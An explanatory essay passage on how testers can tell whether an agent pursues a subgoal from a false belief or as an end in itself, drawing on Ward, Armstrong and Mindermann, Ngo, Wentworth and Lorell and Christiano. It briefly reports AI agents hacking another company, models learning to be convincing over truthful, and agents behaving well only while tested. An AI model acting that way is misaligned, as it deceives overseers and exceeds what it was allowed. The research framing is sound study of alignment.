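The most direct test is to correct the belief and see whether the agent still pursues the subgoal. If it stops at once, it probably wanted the subgoal only for its expected results. The result is less clear if the agent continues, because it may want the subgoal for its own sake, but it may also be acting from habit, have failed to work out what the correction implies, or not have believed it.

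A tester can make the end worthless instead of waiting for the means to stop working. If Mara looked into so many chests that they bored her, she would lose interest in keys even though they still worked, while Joel would not. But a habit can also survive this test, as it may have done in the overtrained rats, and the agent may still value the end more than the tester thinks. The tester can check for the second problem by offering the agent the end directly. If Mara still looks eagerly into an open chest, she still values seeing inside, and the tester can't yet conclude anything from her interest in keys.

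One advantage of supplying more of the means than the agent can use is that the tester doesn't have to tell the agent anything. Someone with ten keys and three chests can see that seven keys are spare if they count. The agents that collected surplus keys in mazes may not have compared the two numbers. A careful person may also keep a few spares in case one breaks. The test is therefore weak for means that serve almost any purpose, such as money, because it is hard to name an amount that could never be useful.

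Another test is to provide the end directly and see whether the agent still pursues the means. If Joel must choose between an open chest and a key, he may take the chest because he is still a little curious about it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that he isn't fond of keys. It is better to open the chests first and offer him the key afterwards. Google DeepMind's researchers did something similar when they sent language models a shutdown notice after the models had submitted their answers.

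Increasing the final reward is the only one of these tests that should make an agent want the means more if it wants them purely as means. The test therefore helps rule out habit and general discouragement, which might make an agent do less but would be unlikely to make it double its offer. It is difficult to use on a trained network, however, because changing the reward in the training program has no effect until someone retrains the network. The designers would have to include chests of visibly different worth in the original training.

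### Guaranteeing an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention, meaning the outcomes an agent chose its action to bring about. Their definition works much like providing the end directly. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow when she waters them.

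Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if there is an alternative for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

Suppose the effort of fetching a key is worth −0.1 to Mara and seeing inside a chest is worth 1. Fetching a key and opening the chest gives her 0.9, and staying at home gives her 0. If the chest were going to open anyway, staying at home would give her 1, which is better than fetching the key, so she intends to open the chest. Joel values having a key at 0.3 and no longer cares about chests, so fetching a key gives him 0.2 after the same effort. Staying at home would still give him 0 if the chest opened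 without him, so he doesn't intend to open it.

By this definition, both collectors intend to have the key, because neither would fetch it if they were going to get it anyway. Ward and colleagues want this result because they think someone who intends an end also intends the steps needed to achieve it. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off first. To separate means from ends, a tester has to guarantee the later outcome and check whether the agent still pursues the earlier one.

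Ward and colleagues connect their own definition with an earlier formal definition of instrumental goals by Tom Everitt and others. Everitt's definition concerns whether an agent choosing optimally could gain or lose by controlling an outcome, while Ward's concerns why an agent chose as it did. In a causal diagram, both require a path from the agent's decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to the agent's utility.

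Ward's main definition of intention uses the world as the agent believes it to be, so Mara can intend to open a chest that the removal firm has already taken. But researchers can rarely read an AI system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to the agent that had learned to run to the end of each CoinRun level. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

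The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy for its utility after every possible change to the environment, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Such an agent would account for every missing chest, so it would never collect useless keys because of an outdated belief. The theorem could therefore apply to Joel, who may be choosing the best policy for someone who likes keys, but it does not apply to Mara before she hears the news.

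### Brandt's repeated reminders

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts at suitable moments, a process Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". Any change in the desire must come from the facts alone, not from rewards, punishments, evaluative language, an adviser's prestige or artificial relaxation. The desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and otherwise rational.

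Brandt applied the test to things that people want for their own sake. He identified these by asking whether a person would still want the thing if they stopped thinking about what it would lead to. This question would help distinguish the two collectors, because Mara would lose interest in keys if she stopped thinking about chests, while Joel would still be interested in them.

Mistaken desires can have sources other than plain misinformation. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists some that Brandt had in mind, including misleading advertising, generalising from untypical examples (as when someone once bitten by a dog comes to dislike all dogs), and severe early deprivation. A person who was poor as a child may keep wanting to accumulate wealth long after the danger of poverty has passed. Piper doubts that reflecting on the poor childhood would remove this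 desire, and suggests that reflection might even strengthen it by giving the person a reason for self-congratulation.

If Brandt is right that facts can weaken a desire for something in itself, then an agent that stops after repeated reminders may still have wanted the means at least partly for its own sake. The speed of the change may help distinguish the cases. Mara should lose interest once she accepts the news and has thought it through. A desire that fades over fifty reminders looks more like a weakening association, or like the learning machine's stored estimate for a key, which fell by a tenth on each visit to the empty room.

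Sennett similarly questions whether the reminders work by informing people. Understanding a fact doesn't seem to require repetition or an ideally vivid presentation, so these may change desires in some other way, as drugs and conditioning can. If reminders remove a desire, that therefore doesn't show that the desire rested on a mistake.

Some desires would survive the treatment, which makes them rational by Brandt's definition. He accepted that people may have learned some of these so firmly in childhood that nothing would extinguish them. Sennett objects that the definition would also count as rational the desire of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job, even though he knows why he lost them. He suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Joel's fondness for keys probably belongs there. Even if it survived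 the reminders, that would not rule out a value error, since he once wanted keys only to open the chests.

### Agents that do not respond as expected

An agent that no longer learns may keep collecting keys whatever the tester does, like the machine whose estimate for a key stayed at 9 in the empty house. Resuming its training might only remove the evidence, because training that doesn't reward keys can weaken both a false forecast and a learned liking.

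An agent that distrusts a report can update on it and still keep collecting keys. Suppose A thinks there is one chance in four that the report of an empty house is wrong. A key that was worth 0.3 to A is now worth 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so A will still take any key that costs less than that. A tester who only records whether A takes free keys will see no difference between A and B. Asking how much each would pay for a key would reveal A's doubt, because A's offer has fallen by three quarters while B's hasn't changed.

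Another useful test is how the agent responds to news about things it doesn't collect. If the neighbour tells Joel that the baker has moved and Joel goes to the new address, he evidently listens to the neighbour and acts on what he hears. His indifference to the news about the chests is then less likely to come from general distrust or an inability to learn.

A false belief is even harder to tell from a changed goal when the desire for the means sustains the belief. Suppose Joel loves keys so much that he persuades himself there must be another chest in the attic. When the neighbour shows him the empty attic, he starts to wonder about the cellar. Joel would still pass several tests for being merely mistaken. He says he wants the keys for the chests, he might bet money that a chest remains, and he might pay more for a key if he heard that the chests contained something wonderful.

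Joel now holds a false belief because he wants keys, so he has both a belief error and a value error. Correcting the belief may never work, because he will replace each lost hope with a new one. If he demanded far more proof that the cellar is empty than he would for any other unwelcome news, that would be the best evidence that wanting keys sustains the belief. But people can be stubborn about a belief for other reasons, such as having defended it in public.

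### When an agent has both reasons

Many agents probably want a means partly for itself and partly for what it brings. Suppose that agent C gets a reward of V for each chest and k for each key, and believes that an extra key will open a chest with probability q. Its highest offer for a key is

offer = qV + k

If q is 0.2, k is 0.1 and a chest earns 1, C offers 0.3, as A and B did. When the chests are gone, C still takes keys that cost less than 0.1, which makes it look like B. When the reward for a chest doubles, C raises its offer to 0.5, which makes it look like A. A tester who used only one of these tests, and recorded only whether C reacted, would mistake C for A or B.

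The amounts give the right one. Raising V by 1 raised the offer by 0.2, so q is 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is what C would pay for a key that opened nothing. This calculation assumes that the offer is the sum of what each reason contributes, which may not be true. For example, a collector might admire a key more because it belongs to a valuable chest.

Ward and colleagues deal with mixed reasons by fixing several outcomes at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7, so giving leaves her with 5. If one benefit were certain whether or not she gave, keeping her money would leave her with only 4, and she would still donate. If two were certain, keeping it would leave her with 8, and she would stop. Fixing one outcome at a time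 would therefore miss all three reasons. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, which the definition correctly treats as a side effect because it would not be in any smallest set of outcomes that, if fixed, would make her stop.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can state its reasons, but they may not be what caused its choice. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked the model to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. After the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana".

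The model's behaviour after the user said "monkey" is better evidence than its account of its plan. A model can write a sensible explanation that had no influence on its behaviour, because it has learned to produce the kind of explanation people give. If a model says it is collecting a key to open a chest, the tester should remove the chest and see whether the model still collects the key.

Even then, the tester's wording may change more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user how to make an explosive, because it refused when the user already knew how.

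Ward and colleagues offer two more plausible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the new sentence corrected a belief. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the first translation came from its goals at that moment. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the same words gave the model information and may have shifted its priorities. Another prompt could name the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. That would show whether the name alone causes the refusal, but not whether it does so by changing a belief or a goal.

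### Changing the environment

More varied tests can remove some of this uncertainty. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may get reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and so prefer shortest paths that pass through y. An observer who sees only this maze can't tell whether the agent gets reward at y or just passes through it on the way to x.

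Moving the walls shows whether the agent has a false belief or a changed goal. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. The agent must therefore get some reward at y, and its choice also gives an idea of how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can find the reward function to any accuracy, except for its units and zero point, which don't affect the agent's choices. They assume that the agent doesn't value every state equally, since such an agent might do anything.

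In each experiment of the method's first stage, the agent chooses one state from each of many pairs, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state forever and a gamble that puts it permanently in either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds show how good the state is. With 100 states, it takes about 7 experiments to find the best, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to measure all the others to within 0.01.

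A state where the agent holds a key forever and can never reach a chest would clearly separate A from B. The key's only possible worth there is any reward it gives in itself, so only B would treat the state as better than an empty room.

But the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so it must understand each new one. This assumption rules out the belief errors that the experimenter may be trying to detect. If A still believed that the key might open a chest, it would choose to hold the key, and the experimenter would conclude that it liked keys.

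Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the most accurate combination of maze and method they tried was off by more than 5 for some square. They recommend choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

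### What behaviour cannot settle

Without the assumption that the agent chooses well, even complete knowledge of its behaviour is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains everything besides the reward function that affects the agent's choices, including biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof only needs a planner that produces the same policy for every reward function.

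Somebody who picks up every key in a house without chests could therefore fit any of these descriptions, among many others.

| What the collector wants | How the collector chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Keys | Well |
| To see inside chests | Well, apart from a false belief that chests remain |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed rule to pick up keys |
| To avoid keys | By always doing what serves this goal worst |

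Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to choose among the many that fit. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the collector's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The explanation with a fixed rule and no goals is hardly longer than that description, whereas a realistic account of a person's goals and biases has to include much more. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds very little to a program, so an explanation in which the person hates everything they seem to like is about as simple as the original.

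The argument is partly informal here, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their result should hold in any reasonable language, and philosophers and mathematicians have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

More tests do not remove the problem, because it arises even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would respond to bad news, open chests and larger rewards. If Mara stops collecting keys after the neighbour's visit, she may still have wanted them for their own sake but had a strange rule of giving up whatever she likes when someone mentions a removal firm.

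Mara's behaviour alone does not exclude that explanation, though nobody would believe it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that ruling out such explanations takes "normative assumptions", assumptions about a person's goals or way of choosing that observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

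The assumptions that rule out absurd explanations, such as that Joel hates keys and always acts against his own wishes, may not settle his case. It is much harder to choose between a liking for keys and a stubborn belief in one more chest, because both are ordinary human failings.

A test's assumptions about how people choose can also decide its answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many methods for learning people's goals assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Such a method will treat a mistake that someone makes every time as a preference. Given only Mara's behaviour before the neighbour's visit, it would infer that she liked keys. Other methods estimate particular weaknesses, such as short-sightedness, together with the person's goals. Even the method in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, which separates goals from false expectations, relies on axioms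 about how people choose.

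## Is there a sharp line between the two kinds of error?

Even if nobody can tell whether Joel likes keys or is stubbornly hoping for one more chest, one of the two answers could still be correct. Some writers on AI think the difference between wanting a thing as a means and wanting it as an end is always definite. Others think the difference is a matter of degree, or that some trained networks have no beliefs and goals to tell apart.

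### Where the worth comes from

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, draws the line sharply. It describes the world as a web of events linked by cause and effect. Terminal value usually belongs to a single event and stays the same whatever happens next. Instrumental value depends on what an event leads to, so a change in later events can remove it.

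Adding instrumental values to terminal ones counts the same good more than once. Suppose that seeing inside a chest is worth 10 to Mara and that she is sure to reach one. Having a key is then worth 10 to her, and so is standing at the chest with the key in her hand. The three numbers add up to 30, but she will enjoy only one thing worth 10. Joel enjoys seeing inside chests as much as she does, and having a key is also worth 3 to him in itself. Both of these values are terminal, so his total is 13.

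Mixed desires like Joel's don't blur this line. If he learns that the chest is gone, the key's value of 10 as a means should disappear, as Hume's argument predicts, but its value of 3 for its own sake should remain.

An object's worth can come from its consequences in two senses, since it may have been learned from them or may still change when they do. A learning machine still gave a key a value of 9 after the chest had gone. That value is instrumental by its history, but once learning has stopped it behaves more like a terminal value. Whether it still depends on the chest varies with whether more training counts as a correction or only new information does, so the line is sharp only once someone has decided that. Checking where the machine stores the number doesn't settle the question, because some bonuses in a reward function work exactly like starting estimates.

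People don't keep a clear record of which of their goals serve which others. Yudkowsky rarely sees them lose track of plans they made themselves, but often sees them become confused when they discuss means and ends in the abstract. So a person may drop a useless errand at once and still be unable to say which of their desires are terminal.

### Strategies that harden

Richard Ngo, who wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, thinks the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is itself confused, and compares goals to genes. Someone could try to divide genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which organisms pass on for their own sake. The division would even make some correct predictions. The genes for chlorophyll are so crucial to plants that they seldom change. Anyone who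 called them terminal would expect a plant's other genes to evolve in ways that help pass them on, and they do. But the chlorophyll genes persist because they evolved early, other genes came to depend on them, and replacing them now would break too much, not because they are preserved for their own sake.

According to Ngo, human values grow in a similar way. People start with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. He would describe the result by asking which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace.

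A gradual distinction fits some lives better than a sharp line does. Suppose a woman moves to a city for a job she wants only for the salary. Ten years later, her friendships, daily routine and children's school all depend on it. If she inherits enough money to live on, she may well hesitate to leave. Most of what has changed is how much else depends on the job, rather than whether she wants it for its own sake.

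Training could turn a strategy into a goal in an AI system too. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect a system to be more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could keep reinforcing the pursuit of resources until it became a goal in itself. They compare this to the human desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors.

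A goal can be hard to replace even if nobody wants it for its own sake. A diabetic who needs insulin will give up almost anything else first, but would happily stop taking it if a doctor cured the disease. One reply to Ngo gives chocolate as an example of a plainly terminal desire, because people like the taste whatever it leads to. Yet that desire is much easier to override, even for an instrumental reason such as avoiding sugar. If being hard to replace made a goal more terminal, insulin would wrongly count as more terminal than chocolate.

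Ngo could answer that he wants to replace the distinction, not measure it. His questions may well be better for predicting which of two conflicting goals an agent will give up, but they are worse for predicting what an agent will do when it learns that a means no longer works, as the insulin example shows.

Critics also doubt that hardening is as common as Ngo suggests. Many people do a job for years without growing to love it, and people sometimes love something the first time they try it, even though it served no earlier goal.

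People also disagree about whether hardening is a fault. Ngo thinks that early values are vague, and that people develop them into richer goals that satisfy the original ones and go far beyond them. One critic replied with the example of a small research charity that grows into a giant corporation and acquires new goals, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. The critic suggested that the founders should press a button to prevent this if they had one and using it had no downside. The corporation has a value error by the founders' standard but not by its own later standard. Ngo's account explains how such a change could happen, but it doesn't show that the founders should welcome it.

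### Networks without separate beliefs and goals

Both accounts assume that the agent has goals, but a trained policy only has to turn observations into actions. It may do so through many local impulses, such as moving towards a key when one is near and towards a chest when carrying a key. If nothing in the network represents what keys lead to, it has no forecast about keys that could be false, and nothing in it would make its attraction to keys a liking for them rather than an expectation of what they bring. The question of which error the network makes would then have no answer.

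This claim is stronger than Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour, which is compatible with an agent having definite goals that someone could find by looking inside it.

Some agents do have separate parts to inspect. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe PlaNet, an agent that plans with several learned models. One predicts which state will follow an action, and another predicts the reward in a state. If PlaNet pursued useless keys, researchers could at least look for the fault in one model or the other.

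For networks without this design, the evidence is incomplete. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite a study in which agents playing a simple car-racing game learned to predict the results of their actions without being trained to do so. In another study, by Guez and colleagues, networks developed something like planning, which also worked on harder problems than those in training. Such networks may therefore contain something like beliefs. It is less clear whether they also contain separate goals, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann leave open how far existing networks have them. They expect goals to become more common, because planning towards an outcome makes good use of limited data. If they are right, the claim that there is nothing to classify will apply better to simple game-playing policies than to advanced systems.

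A system may also respond to information as the distinction describes, even if its network has no neat boundary between beliefs and goals. The language models that accepted a shutdown once their task was finished behaved as if they had wanted to stay on only to finish it, which is useful to know whether or not such a boundary exists.

### A desire that changes over time

Perhaps a subgoal can start as a belief error, when an agent adopts it because of a false belief, and become a value error once the agent would pursue it without that belief. This fits Mill's miser and some of Merton's officials. It also explains why the same information might lead someone to drop a subgoal in their first week but have no effect ten years later.

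But the error often begins after the agent adopts the subgoal. Mara and Joel were both right to start collecting keys, because the house was full of chests then. Mara's belief became false only when the removal firm came. Alice's assistant never shared her false belief about vegetables. The important moment is when the desire stops depending on the belief, which may be years before anyone tests whether it still does.

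It may also happen gradually. Suppose Joel thinks an extra key gives him a 0.3 chance of opening a chest worth 1. His liking for keys starts at 0 and grows by 0.02 a year. Picking up a key takes 0.1 in effort. The table shows what a key would be worth to him before and after he learned that the chests were gone.

| Years of collecting | Worth while he expects chests | Worth after the news | Does he still pick up keys? |
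| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.08 | No |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |

He stops if he hears the news before the fifth year and carries on if he hears it later, even though his liking grows at the same rate throughout. If a key took him only 0.05 in effort, this change in behavior would come after two and a half years. A gradual change in what an agent wants can therefore produce an abrupt change in what it does, at a point that depends partly on how much effort the means takes.

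In Joel's case, the sharp account and the gradual one are both partly right. The value he places on a key because of chests differs in kind from the value he places on the key itself, because only the first depends on chests. But the value he places on the key itself grows from nothing to two fifths of the total over ten years. Picking any single year as the start of the value error would be arbitrary, though it would be odd to deny that Joel has changed.

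### What better information does to each error

The distinction matters most when someone tries to repair an agent. A better model of how the world works should make incompetent failures rarer, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that it can also help an agent with a biased model of reward pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Imagine a machine that should open chests but plans with a reward model that favours keys. It works in a block of flats, and every key it takes locks a resident out. It finds 12 keys in an hour with a poor map and 20 with a good one, so it locks out eight more people when it has the good map. A second machine has the right goal but the same poor map, and it wastes the hour carrying a single key to rooms without chests, which a good map would prevent.

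An agent's competence in new conditions doesn't always reveal which error it has made. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use Langosco's key-collecting agents as an example of competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but those agents' detours may have come from a false forecast. If so, a better model of what keys do would have helped them. Developers need to know why an agent is pursuing keys before deciding that more knowledge would be useless or harmful.

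Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that a very capable system might not adopt the right goal even if it understood what its developers had wanted, because training selects its goals and the system doesn't choose them. Training favours goals that earn high reward, whether or not the developers intended them. For example, if human supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a system may learn to aim at being convincing, since that earns more reward than telling the truth. Understanding the supervisors better would then make the system more convincing.

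### What a subgoal loses when it becomes an end

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that a subgoal is also safer while it remains a means. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa, there will be no cake. So the baker takes care not to damage anything else the cake requires while getting the cocoa.

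The paper's next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, baking it is just a means to that success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools. Other chefs are working towards the same end, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them. Almost any dish requires clean plates and counter space. A chef who wanted only his own cake might grab as much of both as possible, but this chef leaves them free for his colleagues.

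Wentworth and Lorell think this restraint resembles corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The restraint could disappear if the chef came to value the cake for its own sake. Suppose the restaurant has six eggs left. A cake would use all of them and earn 10, but the same eggs would earn 15 at breakfast. A chef who wants only what is good for the restaurant saves them. If he also values the cake itself at 4, he still saves them, because the cake's total value to him is only 14. If he values it at 6, the total is 16 and he bakes the cake.

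A false belief has a different effect. A chef who wrongly thinks somebody has ordered a cake will bake one needlessly, but he will still leave the counter clear for his colleagues. But his restraint depends on his other beliefs. If he wrongly thinks nobody wants breakfast, he will use up the eggs.

The restraint may come from having several things to protect rather than from the nature of instrumental goals. A chef who loved both cakes and tidy kitchens for their own sake would also take care not to wreck the kitchen while baking. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post similarly suggested that a larger goal usually produces many subgoals, none important enough to override the rest. The argument is therefore most convincing when the new end is strong enough to override the agent's other aims.

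Wentworth and Lorell go further and ask whether an AI system needs a terminal goal at all. They suggest building one whose goals are all of the instrumental kind. Such a system would avoid interfering with things that are useful for almost any purpose, so it would mostly avoid interfering with people, whatever they wanted. They offer this as a research direction and report no experiments.

Commenters objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. One critic predicted that a system with no terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only as far as this didn't interfere with other plans for a wide range of goals. That would protect people only if the range included what they need, and another commenter observed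 that a chef's restraint does little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

Even agents who share an end don't always show each other restraint. A head chef who closes the restaurant to renovate it serves the restaurant but leaves the other chefs unable to cook or earn. An agent also has little reason to leave resources free for an adversary. Whether an agent pursues an instrumental goal in a friendly way therefore depends heavily on which larger goal it serves and who else shares that larger goal.

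### Does a mistaken means count as a failure of alignment?

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment would allow for many mistakes about means. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best, and who may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect and still be aligned. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP.

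Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition the assistant is aligned, because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is mistaken about how to do that. An aligned assistant would also try to find out which fruit the operator prefers if the question seemed important enough.

Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because nobody has a clear account of what it means for an AI system to try to do something. One can't infer what a system is trying to do just from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, for instance, but few people are trying to have as many children as possible.

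Alice's assistant could be described as trying to please her but being wrong about what she wants, or as trying to serve vegetables. Critics of the definition have asked where being wrong about someone's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. One reasonable test is to give the assistant good evidence that Alice eats vegetables only for her health and that they do nothing for it. If it starts offering ice cream, it was trying to please her, but if it understands the evidence and still serves vegetables, it isn't aligned in Christiano's sense. A system also isn't aligned merely because it did what someone literally told it to do, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out about OpenAI agents that hacked another AI company in July 2026.

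People who are harmed may not care whether the cause was a bad goal or a false belief. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after faulty sensor readings led an automatic system to push their noses down, and more than 300 people died. The system was not an AI, but it responded to the readings as its designers intended. An AI with good goals and bad information could be just as dangerous.

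Whether such a failure counts as misalignment depends on how the word is defined. *Position*, Paper Notes' summary of a 2026 paper on competing uses of the term, lists three ideals: that advanced AI has no goals that would lead it to take over, that AI in use meets outside ethical or social standards, and that its measurable behaviour matches what the developer intended. A well-meaning assistant that makes a harmful mistake could satisfy the first ideal and fail the other two.

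Christiano agrees that mistakes can do harm, but he prefers the narrow definition because he thinks the problems it leaves out are much less urgent and probably need different methods. Some critics accept his division but doubt his priorities. A well-meaning AI might persuade people with wrong moral arguments, or give them new powers faster than their values can adapt, and better motives alone would not prevent either.

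*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a practical reason for treating mistakes separately. A mistake involves no adversary, so standard engineering practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk. The paper considers severe harm significantly less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and concentrates on the latter two.

Tests reveal a mistake only if they include conditions in which the mistake matters. Shah's shield collectors performed well in runs of 25 steps. Their fault appeared only in longer runs, whether or not a false forecast caused it. But an agent that is only misinformed about how to reach a shared goal has no reason to hide its mistake. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that an agent with the wrong goal might behave well until the tests were over if it knew that people were testing it.
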